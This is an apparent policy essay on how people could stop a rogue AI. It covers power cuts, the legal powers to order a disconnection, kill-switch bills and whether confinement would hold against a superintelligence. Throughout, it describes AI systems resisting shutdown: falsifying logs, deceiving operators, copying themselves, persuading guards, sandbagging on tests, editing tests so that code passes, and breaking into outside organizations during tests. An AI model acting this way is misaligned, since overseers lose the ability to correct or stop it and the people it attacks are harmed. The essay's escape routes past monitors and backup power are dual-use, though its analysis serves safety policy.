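Even the largest single site is well below that level. Several large campuses in one region would have to shut down in stages, each reducing its load while power stations adjusted. Staff who had practiced this could do it in minutes, but a system trying to escape could use that time.

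### One server out of a hundred thousand

Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data center in operation in September 2026 had 946 megawatts of power for its computers. A server with eight H200 chips draws about 10 kilowatts and has 1,128 gigabytes of fast memory, just enough to hold a 1-terabyte model. Its share of the site's power is

10 kW ÷ 946,000 kW ≈ 1 ÷ 95,000,

or roughly a hundred-thousandth. A home charger for an electric car draws about as much as this server, and a portable generator from a hardware store could run it. No utility would notice the extra load on a warehouse or a small office.

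The world's 20.2 million AI chips would fill about 2.5 million such servers, although many of the chips have less memory than an H200. The researchers who counted the chips expect about a million to remain missing after a serious search, which would fill 125,000 servers. Officials couldn't cut the power to all of these servers without blacking out most of the places where people live and work.

A single server, however, could generate only 5,000 tokens per second in total. That is enough for about 80 streams at the speed of today's leading models, while the large site could run millions. The server would also need about four years to train a new model with 10^24 FLOP. Cutting the power to the big sites would therefore still deprive an escaped system of most of its speed and most of its running copies, and give people more time to find the remaining ones.

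### The Brown University white paper

In October 2026, Colgan and colleagues published the most detailed study of an electrical shutdown. It covers only the United States, and only the sites where finished models run, which are smaller and more numerous than the sites that train them. They describe six responses to an AI that people can no longer control, and put cutting the grid connection last because it is the least precise and most costly.

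| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | The developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it from the network voluntarily and cancel its passwords | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
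| 4 | Shut down the facility | The data center operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised; a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force others to disconnect it from the network | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6 | Cut the grid connection | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

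The sixth step matters only if the earlier ones fail. The developer might refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, or be unable to. The AI might have turned the developer's monitoring and passwords against it. Or people might not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. These failures are more likely to happen together than unrelated accidents would be, because an AI that wanted to keep running would try to cause all of them, for example by feeding false records to its operators or deceiving the people who could order a shutdown.

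In the white paper's main example, which falls far short of a global catastrophe, a developer licenses a leading model to a mid-sized firm. The firm adapts the model for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented space in a shared data center. The license limits what the firm may build, but it gives the developer no way to stop the finished agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new accounts under the firm's billing relationship and extracts payments that it presents as consulting fees. The firm sees nothing wrong because the agent falsifies the logs.

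Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware because a power cut would be most useful against such a system. The developer would stop a weaker one, and in a catastrophe officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. The example seems realistic after the summer's incidents, in which agents from two companies attacked outside organizations. It also shows that a power cut is useful in only a narrow range of cases, since staff at the shared data center could unplug the firm's servers in minutes without touching the grid. The sixth step is needed only if they won't or can't.

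The white paper identifies five problems that could defeat an order to cut the power, including the difficulty of finding the hardware, backup power on site, and uncertainty about which laws and institutions apply. Finding the hardware is probably the worst problem, since officials can't send an order without knowing the address. A model may run in several data centers at once, and an investigator can't tell from the name on a cloud account which building to visit. Colgan and colleagues also concede that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can move to other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

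### Who may order a disconnection

The white paper's main legal finding is that if the US government decided tomorrow to stop an AI by cutting its electricity, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules were not written for a customer who had to be disconnected urgently because of what its computers were doing to people thousands of miles away.

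If nobody shuts the system down voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts, and that cutting grid power is a weak backstop at best. American judges can issue an emergency order within a day, sometimes without hearing the other side, but somebody has to bring the case, show a legal basis for it and name the right defendant. A comparable operation in 2011 took about five weeks from lawsuit to raids. Microsoft obtained court orders to seize servers that controlled Rustock, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and US marshals helped carry out the seizures in seven cities. That case was less urgent and its planning was deliberately secret, so a court could act faster against a rogue AI, but it would still have to act before a transfer that takes a few hours was complete.

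Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department issue emergency orders, but their purpose is to address power shortages rather than to shut down AI systems. In May 2025 the department ordered a utility to keep a Michigan power plant open past its planned retirement, according to *The President and the Power Grid*. In January 2026 it authorized two grid operators and the utility Duke Energy to tell data centers to start their backup generators during a winter storm (Luke and Harrison, 2026).

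These orders have since become routine. Spotlight PA (2026) reported during a summer heat wave that the department had issued six such authorizations since May for PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic region, and another for the Southwest Power Pool. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) covered one more in October. The orders show that a government can get large data centers off the grid at short notice, but they leave the chips running, and an emergency stop would have to shut them down.

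A separate law lets the president declare a grid security emergency over threats to the power system, such as cyberattacks. The energy secretary can then order measures to protect the grid. An AI's attack on power stations might qualify, but an attack on hospitals or banks probably wouldn't.

Texas has gone furthest towards a physical switch. Its 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, applies to customers with a demand of at least 75 megawatts that connect after 2025. Before they connect, they need equipment that lets the utility cut their load when it has to impose blackouts. Some commentators nicknamed this equipment a kill switch. If a shortage is approaching, ERCOT can also require large customers with enough backup generation to either reduce their demand or run on their own power.

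The Texas law requires hardware that would be useful for stopping an AI, but ERCOT may use its powers only to prevent a blackout, not to stop a program that is attacking hospitals. Data centers that connected earlier are exempt, as are sites below 75 megawatts, which could still hold thousands of 10-kilowatt servers. A legislature could fairly easily change the law to allow shutdowns of dangerous AI systems too. It would also have to give someone control over the generators and batteries, because otherwise the site would keep running without the grid.

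Other grid rules are looser, and they aren't clearly getting stricter. *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (Kyrylenko, 2026), an article in the conservative magazine The New American, reports that in October 2026 federal regulators rejected a plan to make data centers carry more of the burden in shortages. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, will apply its full new standards only to new data centers, exempting up to 30 gigawatts of existing ones. Wiseman and McHale (2026) argue more generally that the institutions responsible for large customers aren't adapting quickly enough.

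Some companies have volunteered to cut their power use. Geman (2026) reported in November, in *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*, that OpenAI had promised to reduce power use at the American campuses it directly develops when extreme weather or other emergencies strain the grid. Staff who regularly reduce a site's load for the grid will learn to do it quickly and safely, which would also help in an AI emergency, but OpenAI would still decide whether to shut down.

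Colgan and colleagues say current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. This criticism applies to bills that create shutdown powers without requiring a working cut-off. Drafting the missing technical rules would take ordinary engineering work. A rule could require a breaker between the batteries and the AI servers, a current list of who can open it, and a yearly test.

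### The price of a false alarm

Companies may hesitate to use a working switch because of the lost revenue. Scientific American cites an estimate that AI data centers can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. For a 946-megawatt site, that is $9.5–11.4 billion a year, or about $1.1–1.3 million for each hour offline. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?* argues that it is hard to get companies to turn off a source of revenue, so they already find reasons to dismiss warning signs, such as models that plan to steal their own weights. Vermeer likewise tells Hall that the incentives work against using even a trivially simple switch.

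False alarms would probably lose an operator little revenue. If they shut down a site for four hours once a month, it would be offline for 48 hours a year, or 0.55% of the time. A developer could tolerate that for training, but customers would find it much harder to accept, because cloud companies often promise at least 99.9% availability, which allows less than nine hours of downtime a year. An operator could reduce the harm by moving customers to a different model at another site, provided the alarm didn't concern that model too.

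Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests to Hall an extreme form of the expiring license, in which each data center chip would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. Backup power could not keep the chips running without these messages, but any network fault longer than a minute would shut them down by mistake.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes that humans keep physical controls for rapidly shutting down energy infrastructure. He separates incidents in which people could regain control by accepting extreme losses from those in which they never could. A manual breaker makes most sense in the first kind, and only if someone is near enough to use it. Data centers often have few staff at night, so the shutdown could be delayed while someone drives to the breaker.

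### RAND's options for an AI that has spread

If copies of an AI are already running around the world, cutting power locally is not enough to stop it. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) studied what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a widespread AI threatened humanity or the survival of the US government. He considered three options: detonating nuclear weapons in space, shutting down the internet, and deploying software to fight the AI. He left out power cuts to data centers because they act locally, but suggested that they would probably be better than nuclear explosions when officials know which data centers to target.

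A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden voltages in wires below. In 1962 the American test Starfish Prime disrupted streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away. Near its peak of 50,000 volts per meter, a pulse would put about 500 volts across a one-centimeter piece of wire, enough to destroy small electronic parts. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the field tenfold, which would reduce the voltage across the same wire to about 50 volts. Many data centers resemble such a building, so a pulse meant to disable them might do more damage to electronics in nearby homes.

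The pulse is strong over a surprisingly small area. Vermeer estimates that one explosion covers about 100,000 square kilometers at more than three-quarters of its peak strength. The contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take

150 million km² × 10% ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions,

with pauses between them so that the atmosphere could recover. Other nuclear powers might see the launches as the start of a war and fire back. The pulses would also cripple the electricity and communications people need to survive and to keep fighting the AI, while shielded robots and stored copies might come through. Nobody can test how well this would work without actually setting off a pulse. Vermeer concludes that it may not be a viable option.

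He describes three ways to shut down the internet.

| Method | What the United States would have to control | Why an AI might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that networks announce to each other | Nearly all the largest backbone providers, most of them probably abroad | It could send traffic through smaller or private networks |
| Shut down the root servers of the domain name system, the internet's address book | 12 organizations, nine of them with headquarters on US territory | Other servers keep copies for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses directly |
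| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | More than 1,000 exchange points and, counting planned ones, 600 cables | Satellites, national networks and private links would remain |

Vermeer considers the second method more manageable than the others, since the remaining three organizations are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But people need the address book much more than a capable AI would. Physical disconnection is harder to evade but also much harder to carry out. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some key cable groups would probably disrupt most traffic, though large technology companies also own private cables. *How to kill a rogue AI*, an article in Vox, notes that stopping a system spread across many servers might mean shutting down large parts of the internet.

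An internet shutdown would do serious harm even if it worked, because banks, emergency services, traffic control, armed forces and factories depend on the internet. A shutdown would stop the copies from spreading and coordinating, but every copy would keep running on its own machine. People would then have to find and remove them without using the internet to organize the search.

The third option is specialized software. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the AI needs. A second type, hunter/killer AI, would track down copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Either type would have to be at least as good as the rogue AI at breaking into computers. The hunter would have a big advantage in computing power, because governments could give it whole data centers while its target would have to steal what it used.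 But a hunter free enough to win might itself escape control, and restricting it tightly might make it lose. Vermeer thinks this option is more likely to work than the other two, though he calls it highly speculative.

Vermeer judges that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has already spread worldwide, so preventing such a crisis is essential. The study is a preliminary analysis with no experiments, but its pessimism seems justified because each option depends on several doubtful assumptions all being true. It also considers only what the United States could do alone and without preparation. This excludes the many local actions, agreed in advance with other countries, that Vermeer thinks governments would have to rely on. Under such agreements, officials in each country could disconnect the data centers on their own territory, using breakers that local staff had already tested.

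## Laws for ordering a slowdown or shutdown

Even a tested breaker is of little use if officials have no legal right to order it opened. Colgan and colleagues found that American officials couldn't lawfully cut an AI's electricity at short notice. In 2026, federal and California politicians proposed new shutdown powers, mostly over the companies that run AI systems rather than their electricity suppliers.

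### Choosing what to switch off

*AI Kill Switches* (2026), by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji of CSET, the Georgetown research group, takes the idea of a kill switch from industrial safety, where automatic systems halt a refinery when conditions become dangerous. It describes several levels at which a switch could stop an AI, from the chips and buildings up to the networks and software the AI acts through. Each level has an owner, not necessarily the developer, who is technically able to carry out an order and can act narrowly or broadly.

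| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Stop one request or one agent | Stop a whole company's account | The developer or a software supplier |
| Network | Block one internet address | Cut the links between many addresses | Cloud providers and internet carriers |
| Physical infrastructure | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a data center | The data center's operator |

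The software examples come from Agent Kill Switch, a product of Salesforce's MuleSoft. Axios reports that it also blocks the credentials an agent needs to do its work.

Before giving an order, officials would have to work out where the incident is coming from and find the least disruptive action that would stop it. They would also need to know who can carry it out, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. If a criminal is misusing a commercial chatbot, blocking an account or an address may be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer noticing may require several broader actions, controlled by different parties.

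Before ordering a slowdown or shutdown, an official has to know which company to contact, and finding that out can be the hardest part. When Hugging Face reported the intrusion in July, OpenAI didn't yet know that its own agents were involved, so an official acting on the report wouldn't have known to call OpenAI.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

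The bill applies to companies that offer customers an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices, and that also earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

At an assumed price of $2.50 per H100-hour, $100 million buys 40 million hours, or about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3's training run would have cost about $7 million at that price, so a similar model would probably be far below the $100 million threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, then a year later a company could match a $100 million system for about $10 million. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to update the definitions every year and could lower the threshold to keep up.

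It is unclear whether the revenue test requires the $500 million to come from the particular system. If it does, a system released in March would be exempt until the following January because it earned nothing the year before. By then, its developer might already be replacing it. DHS would presumably count revenue from earlier models, but the bill should make this clear.

DHS would have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to maintain the ability to stop a system from running, end customers' access to it, suspend particular accounts, and shut it down completely. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says companies would also have to be able to throttle their systems. The bill would only require DHS to consider such a rule, which could include the ability to slow a model's inference or reduce its computing power. That would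 be the closest thing in the bill to a speed limit. The bill does not require companies to test their kill switches.

A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. An incident can qualify because a system's unintended behavior kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage. Even if it causes no harm, an incident counts if the system interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction, hides what it is doing from a monitor, or pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Fifteen days is a long time in an emergency, and California's existing law, SB 53, has the same general deadline but allows only 24 hours when there is an imminent threat, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

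Once DHS determines that an incident has occurred, it may order the company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. It must first consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. DHS must then verify compliance, for instance by inspecting the site.

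The company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS has five days to answer. The order stays in force in the meantime, and if DHS doesn't answer, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

Fines reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The largest AI data center could bring in $26–31 million a day, by the revenue estimate Scientific American cites, so a company might earn more by ignoring an order than it would pay in fines. The Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene, which would probably worry the company more than the fines. Another provision excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them, so a company whose switch failed in an emergency might pay no fine.

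### Whether it would have covered the Hugging Face breach

Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face breach, but the copy on its website has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face reported the intrusion. The bill's text also doesn't fit the breach well.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to two problems with the bill's scope. An incident counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", but the breach began inside OpenAI's own hacking test. (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The bill is also limited to systems that a company offers to others, while most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

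DHS could argue that OpenAI's test wasn't red-teaming, which the bill defines as testing in a controlled environment, because OpenAI had clearly lost control of it. DHS could also point out that GPT-5.6 Sol, a less important participant, wasn't just a research model. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's test was certainly structured. A court could decide either way, so an official with only hours to act would have no clear answer. Anthropic's break-ins raise the same problem, because they also began in tests.

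The exemption has a good reason, since companies need to provoke bad behavior in the laboratory without reporting each instance to the government. Congress could keep the exemption for tests that stay contained and end it as soon as a system reaches an outside computer without permission. It would also have to extend the bill to unreleased models. DHS would still depend on companies to tell it what had happened. *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, notes that many companies have agreed to share models in development with federal agencies, but that no law requires it.

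### Rival proposals

| Measure | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Let DHS order large AI companies to restrict or stop a system | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Senate bill 5417 | Require kill switches | Introduced, not law |
| The Kean bill in the House | Require kill switches | Introduced, not law |
| California's recommendations | Let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency | Awaiting legislation |
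| British kill switch | Let the government shut AI systems down | Rejected by the government in September |

Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before its term ends in early January. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it, but from a stronger position. Broadband Breakfast reports that House Democrats, who will control the chamber from January, have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

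Senate bill 5417 and the bill from Representative Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, would both require a kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues list both alongside Lieu's bill and California's plan, and note that only some of these proposals would let officials order a shutdown. If a law only requires a switch, the company still decides when to use it.

California has moved further than Congress towards covering AI systems still in development. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that included a kill switch in 2024, but revived the idea after incidents in the summer of 2026 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). His executive order of 18 September gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend how to require a switch and how to make companies report more kinds of loss of control. The order didn't itself require a switch (CBS News, 2026, *Newsom order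 forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

The agencies published their recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations would require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. Independent testers would check models during training and development as well as after release, so they would have a role in cases like the Hugging Face breach.

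These powers need legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly after taking office in January, as Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports. Congress could still weaken the plan. The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would in its original form stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That might leave California's shutdown power in place but remove much of the information it depends on. One of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed keeping stricter state laws, but she hasn't yet published the new text. Lieu also wants states to be able to exceed federal requirements.

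### Who should hold the power

The US government has already shut down a leading AI service without a kill switch law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at that scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. In response, law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules for when to use it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

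Supporters of H.R. 9917 can fairly argue that a law with stated grounds, reports to Congress and court review is better than improvising with export rules. An export order is also poorly suited to a rogue AI, because it limits who may use a model, not whether the developer may run it.

The biggest worry, and a plausible one, is that officials would use a shutdown power against companies they dislike. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* describes how the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic in 2026 under a procurement law previously reserved for foreign adversaries such as Huawei. A federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech.

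H.R. 9917 defines an incident so broadly that officials would have a lot of room for such abuse. For example, a coding agent that edits a test so that its faulty program passes is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. If customers' agents met the definition at just a hundredth of the rate of break-ins in Anthropic's tests, ten million runs a day would produce about four covered incidents. DHS could then nearly always find grounds to act against a large company. Its response would have to be proportionate, but DHS would initially decide whether it was and would also hear the first appeal.

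Leaving the decision to companies doesn't solve the problem either. OpenAI let its hacking test continue after an early alert, and companies lose money whenever they shut down a product. A better law would let officials order a stop that expires after, say, three days unless a judge extends it. Three days should be enough time for a first emergency hearing.

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it is still unclear who would decide, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut down AI systems, but that requirement is easier to support than letting a particular official order a shutdown.

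### Shutdowns that do harm

Hospitals, banks and other businesses could suffer if DHS suddenly stopped a model they depend on. H.R. 9917 partly addresses this by requiring DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. One of the options is to move customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. This wouldn't help if the earlier version has the same fault, or if a hospital has never tried working with the backup. The bill's requirement to warn users starts only after DHS has given the order, so hospitals would have to prepare in advance.

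The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and locked its operators out by changing the passwords on its servers. A software switch behind the same passwords would then be useless. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the objection that clever models may try to disable a switch, hide their motives or copy themselves elsewhere, and notes that people have already caught models attempting all three. A law could partly address these problems by requiring a manual breaker as well as a software switch.

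Mistaken shutdowns could easily outnumber justified ones. Suppose DHS receives 100 serious reports a year and only one of them calls for a shutdown. If officials always recognize that one but misjudge 3% of the rest, they will order about three mistaken shutdowns for every justified one. A company could have to wait roughly a week for DHS to reconsider. A week offline would cost the largest data center around $200 million in revenue, twice the amount of damage that would make an AI's behavior a covered incident.

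The best remedy is to start small, as CSET's question about the least disruptive action suggests. Suspending one account by mistake does very little harm, and officials can go further if the problem continues, but they might not have time if an AI is spreading quickly. Supporters also think the commercial cost is smaller than it looks. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that companies able to monitor and stop their agents will win customers in markets where mistakes are more serious.

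### Systems abroad

Unlike a power cut, an order to a company can work across borders. If an American developer rents servers in Norway, its staff in California can stop the model without asking a Norwegian utility. The June order to Anthropic had worldwide effects for much the same reason.

A shutdown order works much less well when the developer is foreign, and hardly at all once people have downloaded the weights. TechRound cites tests in which DeepSeek-R1 put its own survival above human safety in 94% of scenarios. Anyone can download that model, so copies would keep running even if DeepSeek obeyed an American order. DHS would have to consider how companies release their weights when it updates the bill's definitions. A developer that publishes its weights can't keep the ability to shut down every copy, so strictly enforcing a duty to do so would amount to banning the largest companies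 from releasing open models. If DHS exempted open models instead, the rules would not cover the models that are hardest to stop.

The British government rejected calls for a kill switch, arguing that it wouldn't protect the country from superintelligences created in the United States (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*). That objection is reasonable for American superintelligences, but it is a poor reason to do without a switch for less capable systems. British officials could act against a rogue agent on rented servers in Slough if Parliament gave them the power.

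## Whether the limits would hold against a superintelligence

The British argument that a kill switch wouldn't protect anyone from a superintelligence could apply to every limit described so far. Nobody can test this directly, because nobody has built a superintelligence. There are only arguments, some evidence from weaker systems, and two attempts to settle the question mathematically. The arguments are easier to judge when all their premises are stated, because people often leave out the weakest one.

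### People hold the switches

1. Somebody can loosen or remove every physical limit.
2. A superintelligence that does useful work can communicate with that person, if only through its answers.
3. It could find something to tell them that would persuade or deceive them.

If all three are true, somebody will eventually remove the limit.

Someone can loosen almost any limit. A meter that stops a chip once its use reaches a total fixed in the factory comes closest to an exception, but the chip's owner can still buy more chips.

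Operators can do more about communication. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, mention a proposal to let a confined AI answer only yes or no. A 500-word appeal carries very roughly 3,000 bits, so the AI would need about 3,000 answers to convey it, and people choose the questions. But a single false answer could still cause harm, such as a "yes" when an engineer asks whether an unsafe new design is safe.

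The evidence on whether an AI could persuade its guards to release it is thin. Alfonseca and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI in text conversations with two people who were sure they would never let it out. Both let it out. He later played three more games for money and won one. He never published the conversations, and the players had much less at stake than someone guarding a real superintelligence. But a superintelligence might be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

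Splitting the decision among several people helps only against a fairly weak persuader. Suppose three of five officials must agree before anyone can loosen a limit, and each decides independently. If the AI has a 20% chance of persuading each official, it has a 6% chance of persuading at least three. If it has an 80% chance with each, that rises to 94%, so it would do better against this committee than against one official. Requiring all five to agree would lower that to 33%. In practice the officials would read the same reports, and an argument that persuades one of them might persuade the rest.

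### Physical effects nobody has listed

Designers can only block the escape routes they know about. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, uses the air conditioner as an example. Someone in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house might think of running river water over surfaces inside it. They wouldn't recognize a sketch of an air conditioner as a better idea, because they wouldn't know the facts that make it work, such as how a gas's temperature changes with pressure.

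Applied to confinement, the argument is that a box blocks only the physical effects its designers know, and that a superintelligence would know others, at least one of which would let it escape. The related page *strong uncontainability* lists considerations on both sides. People in the 10th century could not have anticipated the 20th, even though their brains were much the same as ours, and it would be odd if we were the first generation to know every relevant fact. But some fields look settled. Chemists understand their subject well enough to be confident that no intelligence could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions.

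In a discussion of formal verification, Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who works on provably safe AI, goes further and cites the physicist Sean Carroll's view that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary human experience. Others in the discussion disagree about how much this helps. One points out that a person who knew only quantum field theory, and had never seen water freeze, couldn't predict the kinds of ice that form under high pressure. This seems right, and it means that knowing the complete laws wouldn't rule out surprises.

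The weakest premise is that one of the unknown effects would let the AI escape the box. A modern engineer locked in an 11th-century cell could sketch an air conditioner, but couldn't build one without copper pipe, a compressor, a refrigerant and electricity, or a helper outside to find them. Similarly, an AI can use an unknown effect only if it can produce that effect with the equipment it controls. Even a bare computer contains billions of switches that give off heat and radio waves, so the risk isn't zero, but shielding, distance and simple hardware all reduce it. Refusing to build anything that people don't understand, as the LessWrong commenter with the packet switch proposed, also reduces it.

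Yudkowsky uses tic-tac-toe to show how a narrow setting limits intelligence. Even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, unless the player can act outside the game. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether the best achievable confidence that a box without rich output channels would hold is closer to 20% or 80%.

### Waiting for a better chance

A capable AI could also wait for people to loosen its limits. People tend to do this for systems that behave well and seem weak, so an AI that wanted more freedom would have a reason to act that way. *Superintelligence 13* notes that Bostrom doesn't think developers can rely on watching how an AI behaves.

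Developers have already seen a crude example of an AI system hiding its abilities. In December 2024, the testing group Apollo Research gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplication problems and a document stating that a high score would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic skills. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. The drop was easy to see because the researchers knew how well the model could do, but they wouldn't have that baseline for a new system.

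An advantage of physical limits is that staff can measure watts, clock speed and FLOP without testing the AI's abilities. The AI can't lower the reading by hiding those abilities, though it could if it tampered with the meter. However, people still set caps partly based on how models behave. Scher and colleagues set one of their thresholds where models had so far "appeared innocuous", and a model that hid its abilities could lead people to set such a threshold too high.

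One participant in the reading group suggested having the AI stop after every small improvement and wait for instructions. This would catch many honest mistakes. But the participant acknowledged that the AI would know more requests were coming and could prepare for them. Each step might look fine to a reviewer who didn't know where they were leading.

The longer people have to guard the system, the more likely it also is that a limit will fail at some point. A limit that has a 99.9% chance of holding on any given day has a 2.6% chance of holding for ten years (0.999^3,650). If the daily chance is 99.999%, the ten-year chance is 96%, but if 50 companies each keep such a system, the chance that all 50 hold for ten years is only 16%.

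These figures treat each day's risk as independent, which is too simple. A box might hold indefinitely if it has no usable flaw, or fail as soon as the AI finds one. People can also repair a flaw after a failed attempt, and they had time to do so after the breaches in the summer of 2026. But a superintelligence might wait until it expected to succeed, and it might need to succeed only once.

Several layers help, provided they don't share a weakness. If three independent layers each fail 10% of the time, all three fail together once in 1,000 attempts. But if 1% of attempts defeat all of them at once, for example by deceiving an engineer with access to everything, the total risk is about 1.1%, 11 times as high. Dividing the engineer's access among several people would then make more sense than adding a fourth layer.

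### Bostrom's dilemma about stunting

Bostrom's objection to stunting was that limits strict enough to make an AI system safe may also make it useless, while a system capable enough to be useful may overcome them. According to *Superintelligence 13*, he considers the right level of stunting hard to hit, which is weaker than claiming that no such level exists.

One reading-group participant proposed restricting the AI's knowledge, using filters to hide weapons, chip design, genetics and all computer code from it. If the AI escaped onto the internet, it would not know how to break into other systems, and the participant guessed that even a moderately superintelligent AI would need several weeks to learn. The participant agreed with Bostrom that such an AI would be of limited use, but thought it would make a good service robot. Another participant doubted that anyone could keep an AI from understanding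 programs, since understanding structure is probably part of general intelligence.

The proposal looks even less attractive now, because developers train the leading models on huge amounts of text that includes code, and programming is one of the main things customers buy them for. More broadly, Alfonseca and colleagues think an AI meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change needs powerful sensors and information about the state of the world, and that such an AI can't be simple enough to verify.

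The severity of the dilemma depends mostly on whether people can check the AI's work. If an isolated AI writes a mathematical proof and a small program can check every step, people can use the theorem without trusting the AI. AI systems now solve famous open problems in mathematics, so an isolated AI that only wrote proofs would still be far more useful than dumb software. A new drug is harder to check, because trials take years and may miss a rare or delayed effect. An AI that runs a company makes thousands of decisions that nobody can check in time, so isolating it would remove most of its value.

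So there is a range of systems that are both restricted and useful, though it leaves out much of what companies want to sell.

### What intelligence can't do without

The simplest argument that the limits would hold is that every computation needs hardware and energy, however clever the program is. If people control the hardware and the energy, they can stop the program.

An AI system cannot run without power and hardware, but people might not control all of the power and hardware it could use, since a portable generator could power a server that holds a large model. Cutting the power should work well against a system in one known building if staff can also shut off the backup supply. It is much less reassuring if the system has already copied itself.

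Some critics argue that mathematics would limit a superintelligence even if it had plenty of hardware. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay that disputes this, cites the example of the technologist Ramez Naam, who points out that many problems become much harder as they grow. If each extra item doubles the work, a thousand times as much computing power can handle only about ten more items, because 2^10 is 1,024.

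According to the essay, though, an AI rarely needs the perfect answer. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a standard example of a hard problem, but programs have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. An AI competing with people would only need to do somewhat better than they do, and small advantages can add up.

Naam's argument also offers little support for compute caps. If a thousand times more hardware lets an AI handle only ten more items, then a cap that removes 99.9% of its hardware reduces the number it can handle by only ten. A cap would do more to limit how many tasks the AI can work on at once.

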